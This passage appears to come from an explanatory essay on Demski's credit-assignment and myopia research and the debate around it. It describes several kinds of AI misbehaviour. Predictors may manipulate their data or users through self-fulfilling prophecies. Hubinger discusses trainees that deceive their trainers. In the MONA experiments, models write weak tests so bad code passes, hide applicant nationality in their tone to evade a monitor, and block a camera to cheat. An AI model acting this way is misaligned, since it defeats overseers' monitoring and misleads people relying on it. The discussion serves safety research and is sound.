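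But somebody still has to specify the right utility function. If the function refers to what humans want, the agent might find it easier to change what they want than to provide it, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

### Would the agent keep this design?

An agent tiles if it would keep its own design when free to change itself or build successors. Not every sensible design tiles. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, which limits the harm from errors in its goal by choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of a trusted set of actions. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve that restraint when it improves itself.

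Demski suspected that two-level systems had the same weakness. An agent that tries to maximise utility when it considers the world and accuracy when it considers its beliefs seemed to him to be "two different consequentialist agents". If the utility-maximising part ever escaped its constraints, it might remove the protection around the beliefs, and with it the structure that had made the system an agent.

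The commenter, probably Byrnes, offered himself as a counterexample. He wants accurate beliefs, and he regards the part of him that forms them as a tool, like a pocket calculator, that doesn't need to share his goals. Byrnes develops the argument in *Reward Is Not Enough*. He would enjoy having a copy of the chess program AlphaZero and would feel no urge to make it care about world peace. If he had full access to his own brain, he would not retrain his senses to maximise reward, because he doesn't want to end up like Ned. He adds that using a tool that doesn't share his goals works only if the tool isn't itself a powerful goal-seeker.

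Byrnes expects the danger to come in the middle of an AI system's development. At first, the system is too incompetent to interfere with its own beliefs. Later, if all goes well, it understands why it should not. He calls the stage between these two the "Fraught Valley". Developers can make it start later by making interference difficult, and end sooner by instilling good motives early. Byrnes calls the task "a terrifying awful mess" but not necessarily impossible.

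Demski basically agreed with this picture and added a final stage, in which a very intelligent system might find good reasons to give itself certain false beliefs. He was willing to accept that because such a system would know the risks.

This exchange greatly weakens the tiling worry. An agent that cares about the world has a practical reason to keep its beliefs accurate, so it could choose to keep the two-level design. But the reply works only if the agent already has such goals and can foresee what interference would do. A learner that knows only its reward signal has neither the goals nor the foresight, and Demski's problem was how such a learner gets started.

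Another commenter objected that the predictor isn't an agent. A standard sequence predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve its accuracy, rather than searching for ways to maximise it. Demski "absolutely" agreed and admitted that he had dramatised the issue. He restated the picture as one agent on top of machinery that is not an agent. The machinery corrects each prediction without planning ahead, and the agent must not be able to manipulate it freely.

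The restatement drops the claim about two masters but keeps the claim that beliefs need protection. It also exposes a difficulty the commenter had raised. People solve integrals by trying one manipulation, then another, rather than by following a fixed procedure, and they choose their steps of reasoning much as they choose actions. Demski thought that highly capable agents would need the same freedom, and that nobody had described how to grant it without letting the agent bias its own conclusions. He suggested that humans may have only a messy solution, in which wishful thinking occurs but nobody can fully choose what to believe.

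### Fuzzy beliefs and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that the two parts need not be separate. In Kosoy's framework of fuzzy beliefs, each possible environment has a degree of membership in the belief instead of a probability. The rule for updating these beliefs depends on the agent's utility function and, in a sense, on its policy. When Demski asked how this worked, Kosoy admitted to having been somewhat confused at first about the correct rule, then posted a full definition.

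Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed these ideas into infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. An example shows why utility then affects updating. Under each of two hypotheses, a light is equally likely to turn red or green. The agent chooses between X and Y if the light turns red, and receives a fixed payment if it turns green.

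| Payoff | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, after red | 6 | 2 |
| Y, after red | 2 | 5 |
| Green, in game 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Green, in game 2 | 0 | 10 |

In game 1, hypothesis 2 is the worst case for both options. Averaged over the two colours, X yields 1 and Y yields 2.5, so the agent chooses Y. In game 2, hypothesis 1 is the worst case, X yields 3 and Y yields 1, so the agent chooses X. The agent sees the same red light in both games, but what it should conclude from the light depends on what it would have received under green. An ordinary Bayesian could ignore the green payment after seeing red, because that payment adds the same amount to both options.

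Utility enters through a fixed rule that guards against bad outcomes, so this is not wishful thinking. But it only partly answers Demski, because although beliefs and goals now work together, the agent still can't be allowed to rewrite the rule that combines them.

Kosoy's approach is less vulnerable to the complaint about AIXI. It defines learning by regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible result, and requires regret to approach zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. This guarantee is about actions, but it holds only for sets of hypotheses that some policy can learn. The current version of *The Credit Assignment Problem* mentions infra-Bayesianism and logical induction as ways to learn without assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

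### Predictive processing and Demski's later view

A commenter raised a further challenge based on predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. The commenter had been reading *Surfing Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andy Clark's book on the theory, and thought it made Demski's distinction between prediction and action implausible. According to the theory, the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations of a moving arm, and the muscles then make the prediction come true. One process would thus handle both perception and action.

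Demski agreed this theory was relevant but suspected it hid the problem. The brain might plan by the same process of inference it uses to perceive, but both would depend on a model it had learned separately, and that learning could itself be the protected layer. Demski also wondered whether the theory relied on a solution that evolution had supplied, which would explain how evolved creatures work but not how to build artificial agents.

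A person who predicts that she will stand up, and then stands, is right. She would be equally right if she predicted that she would stay seated and then stayed seated. Accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either action, so her preference must come from something else.

Demski returned to the question some years later, after chatbots had become common, and doubted that any system was purely epistemic. A prediction that people read can change what they do, so he regarded beliefs as a type of decision. A predictor trained for accuracy could still learn to use its predictions as actions. One that ignored its own influence would be safer in some ways, but if many people trusted it, it could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski therefore wanted predictors to take some responsibility for their effects and to leave important decisions to humans.

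The researcher on the other side of that discussion still preferred two levels. Accuracy alone should train the beliefs, and preferences should matter only where several predictions would each come true if the system made them. Any other influence from preferences would work against the training process, and training might produce a way around it.

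## Does learning always produce short-sighted agents?

Demski's claim that learning to act requires a model is one of two premises behind a larger conjecture in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. The other is that models always give rise to some form of myopia. If both were true, no learning scheme would reward full agency, the pursuit of a goal through every available channel of influence. Demski calls this "all pretty out there" and does not claim to believe it with high probability. REINFORCE is a plausible counterexample to the first premise. The second rests on one puzzle about being predicted and on ideas from the other posts in the sequence.

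### Full and partial agency

Demski took the term "myopia" from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who used it for an agent that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. The sequence's opening post, *Partial Agency*, groups myopia with other cases in which an agent doesn't use some of the influence it has. For example, when people's beliefs don't match the world, they change the beliefs and leave the world alone, and they do the opposite with desires. Another example is a machine that lets its owners switch it off, which gives up one way of achieving its goals.

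Demski had long assumed that agents would shed such limits, since an agent that uses more channels gets more of what it wants, so attempts to engineer the limits would fail. But partial agency seemed to be everywhere in nature. Demski suggested, tentatively, that learning rewards it by default. To learn, an agent has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback, so an attempt tends not to get credit for its effects on much later ones. Even without formal episodes, a learner usually discounts distant rewards or relies on an ergodic environment, and either creates a soft boundary.

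At this stage, Demski explicitly declined to conjecture that all learning algorithms produce partial agents. About three weeks later he proposed such a conjecture, but he admitted that it was vague and gave a reason to doubt it: an agent whose decisions at different times conflict has a motive to redesign itself until they agree, which would push it towards full agency.

### Why a predictor leaves its data alone

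Prediction is Demski's clearest case of learning that produces short-sightedness. Suppose a neural network could lower its total error by answering today's question slightly wrongly, because doing so would make tomorrow's question much easier. Training corrects the network one question at a time, so today's correction weakens whatever produced the bad answer. Tomorrow's correction strengthens whatever gives the easy answer, which may be a part of the network that had nothing to do with the manipulation. The manipulating part alone is weakened, while other parts share in the strengthening, and eventually it becomes too weak to continue. These free riders resemble the parasites in Holland's economy of rules, but here they are useful because they stop the predictor from tampering with its data.

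The protection is fragile, because training can strengthen a part of the network that happens both to manipulate the data and to exploit the result. Reinforcement learning usually lacks this protection, because it is designed to credit earlier actions with later rewards.

The argument also covers only influence on later questions. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the second post in the sequence, deals with self-fulfilling prophecies, which can improve a forecaster's score on the current question. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster must predict whether a bank will survive. A forecast of failure starts a run on the bank and comes true 99% of the time, while a forecast of survival comes true 90% of the time. A forecaster that cares only about its score on this one question does best by predicting failure. A commenter on *Partial Agency* raised the more drastic possibility that a very capable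 predictor might take over the computer and overwrite the recorded answer. Demski agreed that myopia alone does not guarantee that a predictor will fit its beliefs to the world.

### Defining myopia

In October 2019, Demski proposed a definition of myopia that uses a weight *f*ₙ(*i*) for how much reward *i* should count in decision *n*. In the simplest version, absolute myopia, a decision's own immediate reward has a weight of 1 and every other reward has a weight of 0. More generally, Demski calls a set of weights myopic if decisions made at different times cannot all serve one consistent goal.

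Suppose that an agent weights future rewards by 1/(1 + delay)² each time it makes a decision, and that it can have a reward of either 10 at step 10 or 15 at step 11.

| Time of decision | Value of 10 at step 10 | Value of 15 at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10/121 = 0.083 | 15/144 = 0.104 |
| Step 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/4 = 3.75 |

At step 0 the agent prefers to wait for the 15, but at step 10 it takes the 10. At step 0 it would bind its later self to wait if it could. This reversal never happens with exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same number for each step of delay. At 0.9 per step, the 15 is worth 1.35 times as much as the 10 at both step 0 and step 10.

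These weights cannot describe some cases Demski had in mind, such as self-fulfilling prophecies, so he also proposed a broader definition. It treats myopia as refusing certain Pareto improvements, changes that benefit some decisions by their own standards and harm none. Suppose every step of a game costs half a point, cooperating costs another half point, and having cooperated on the previous step earns one point. A player who always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one who always cooperates gets 0 on each step after the first. Every decision after the first would therefore be better off under constant cooperation, but an absolutely myopic player defects every time.

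Demski found the broader definition less satisfying because it describes only what an agent fails to do, whereas the weights describe what it is trying to do. But the broader definition allowed him to state the conjecture that no learning system can be set up so that it eventually learns to take all the Pareto improvements.

### A predictor that the agent can outthink

An agent can be myopic in this broader sense even if it cares about the future. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1 million in a second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent then takes either the second box or both.

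In Gary Drescher's variant, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows only in general terms how the agent makes decisions, while the agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done. Whatever that is, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves the second box empty. Because of its extra computing power, the agent ends up with $1,000 instead of $1 million.

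Agents that use decision theories based on logical induction fail in the same way, and their experience reinforces the mistake. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant considers an agent that occasionally picks an action at random to learn what each action yields. The predictor cannot foresee these random choices, so the agent learns that its action makes no difference to the prediction.

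Suppose the agent takes its less favoured option 5% of the time, and the predictor fills the second box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take only that box. While the agent favours one box, the second box holds $950,000. Taking one box earns $950,000 and taking both earns $951,000, so the agent learns to favour both. The second box then holds only $50,000, but taking both still earns $1,000 more than taking one. The agent ends up about $900,000 poorer, even though it compared the two options correctly each time.

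Demski had already proposed a patch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how it uses everything it learns later. The predictor has time to work out the early choice, so the agent does best by choosing a policy of taking one box. Demski called this "just a dirty trick", because it offers no principled way to decide how early to choose. The agent has to choose before it knows the prediction, but after its beliefs are good enough to choose sensibly. *The Credit Assignment Problem* adds that for any version of the patch, someone can construct a problem in which the agent chooses too late.

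In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a learner using value-based reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, can settle on a policy only if every action the policy takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem fails this test, because when the predictor expects the agent to take one box, taking both would earn $1,000 more. This supports Demski's second premise for agents that choose by comparing the estimated values of actions, but does not establish it for every kind of model.

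### Hypotheses that profit from surprises

In February 2020, Demski ended the sequence with a case in which partial agency does harm. Evolution favours genes that do better than their rivals, even if everyone ends up worse off. A gene that made the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers, would spread and could drive a species to extinction. Demski argued that Bayes' rule can reward hypotheses in much the same way.

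Suppose a predictor is made of many hypotheses, each of which can write messages in a diagnostic log that people read. One hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%. Its messages prompt people to do things that it predicted with probability 0.9 and its rivals predicted with probability 0.1. Each such event multiplies its odds against the rivals by nine.

| Events so far | Probability of the hypothesis | The whole system's forecast of the next event |
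|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |

If the hypothesis had instead caused events that all the competing hypotheses also predicted, it would have stayed at 1%. The free-rider argument therefore protects a predictor from manipulation only when the competing hypotheses share the benefit. A hypothesis that makes the world harder for the others to predict is the only one that benefits. Once the system has learned to expect one kind of surprise, the hypothesis can gain more only by causing a new kind.

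The problem can arise without the log, since people may also act on the predictions themselves. Demski compares it to a betting market on how long public figures will live, which would in effect pay for assassinations. But the problem requires a hypothesis that can both cause an event and foresee it, and Demski's example assumes that people will act on the hypothesis's messages while it still has a low probability. One reader doubted that part of a neural network would begin doing this by writing random messages. Hubinger answered that it could, if it predicted its own messages better than competing parts did and if the messages were part of what the system had to predict.

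### What causes the short-sightedness?

Rohin Shah offered a simpler explanation of partial agency. He imagined an ideal learner outside the universe that simulates all of history, computes the reward at the end, improves the agent, and repeats until the agent is optimal. That agent would have full agency. A learner inside the universe has to use smaller pieces of data, such as single questions or episodes, and usually treats them as independent samples, so it gets no credit for the influence of one piece on another.

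Demski at first accepted this explanation, then decided that the independence assumption was irrelevant. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, uses its whole history and doesn't treat observations as independent. Yet free riders would undermine a manipulative hypothesis there too, because a hypothesis gains probability from an easy prediction whether or not it helped make the prediction easy. A learner that uses its whole history can therefore still be short-sighted. Shah replied that he had offered independent samples only as an especially clear example. Shah's broader point, that a learner inside the world always leaves something out, still stands and is close to Demski's own view.

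Shah also doubted that training could keep a capable system short-sighted. If the system was trying to maximise some simple function of the world's history, it could work out what its training had ignored. Demski answered that he was describing what training rewards as long as "the rules of the game remain intact", and that a very intelligent agent might change the rules.

Hubinger objected that training might select a full agent that merely looks myopic. An agent with long-term goals can behave well during training because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers. Hubinger added that full agency might be simpler to represent than partial agency, in which case training could favour it. Demski replied that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators should eventually lose, however simple they are. He conceded that they might still appear in practice, where training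 runs are finite.

Hubinger wanted a stricter kind of myopia, in which an agent judges its output without considering any of the consequences. Demski worried that this distinction could be meaningless, because any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results.

A reader named Ofer thought that evolutionary algorithms would produce far-sighted learners. If some members of a population make the next round of questions easier, he argued, they should do better in that round and leave more copies. Demski pointed out that every member gets the easier questions, so the ones that made them easier have no advantage over the rest. Ofer agreed and retracted the argument.

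### Learners that change their own data

The retraction may have gone too far. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would sacrifice immediate performance to do better later. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, so the trick reduces total error if it removes more than that on the next step. The other test is the game described above, in which cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains one on the next step. The learners were supposed to maximize only the immediate reward, so a learner that mostly cooperated failed the test.

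Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent, even though each learner still optimised only its immediate result.

This differs from Ofer's example because each learner had its own copy of the environment and so benefited from its own investment. When Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through the copies, the benefits went to others and the failures fell almost to the level of plain learners. In the worst case, with ten learners and a replacement round after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. These results fit well with the free-rider argument that selection rewards far-sighted behaviour when the learners that invest get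 the benefits, and mostly stops doing so when the benefits are shared.

Q-learning failed in a different way. With all future rewards discounted to zero, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But the learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. It therefore credits its current cooperation with a reward that came from cooperating earlier. This credit assignment error makes a supposedly myopic learner act as if it were planning ahead.

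Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices change what users like and which users stay. Over 20 trials, population-based training made its predictions more accurate but changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. Rotating the learners did not solve the problem. Because the simulation had this drift built in, it shows how a training method can amplify the drift but not how large the drift is on real platforms.

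### Training agents to be short-sighted

Developers might also want myopia as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). Their method rewards an agent only for its current step, but the reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later. The agent can learn long-term plans that make sense to the overseer, but has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward only in later steps.

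In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With the short-sighted method, its code scored lower on its own tests but better on high-quality tests that the researchers held back.

In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The short-sighted model did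 not, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

These results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach far-sighted tricks, but only within an episode, which lasted two steps in both language-model experiments. Because nothing rewarded the model for influencing the next application, the results are compatible with Demski's conjecture. But they also show that a partial agent can still plan far enough ahead to cause trouble.

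The source of the overseer's judgment was crucial. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced that judgment with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hidden signals returned. The method depends on keeping such results out of the approval, unlike actor-critic methods, which train the critic on what happens. As a result, the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers.

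In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. Using the original team's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under the short-sighted method, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. The overseer in that version was perfect, and Heath replaced it with one that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.
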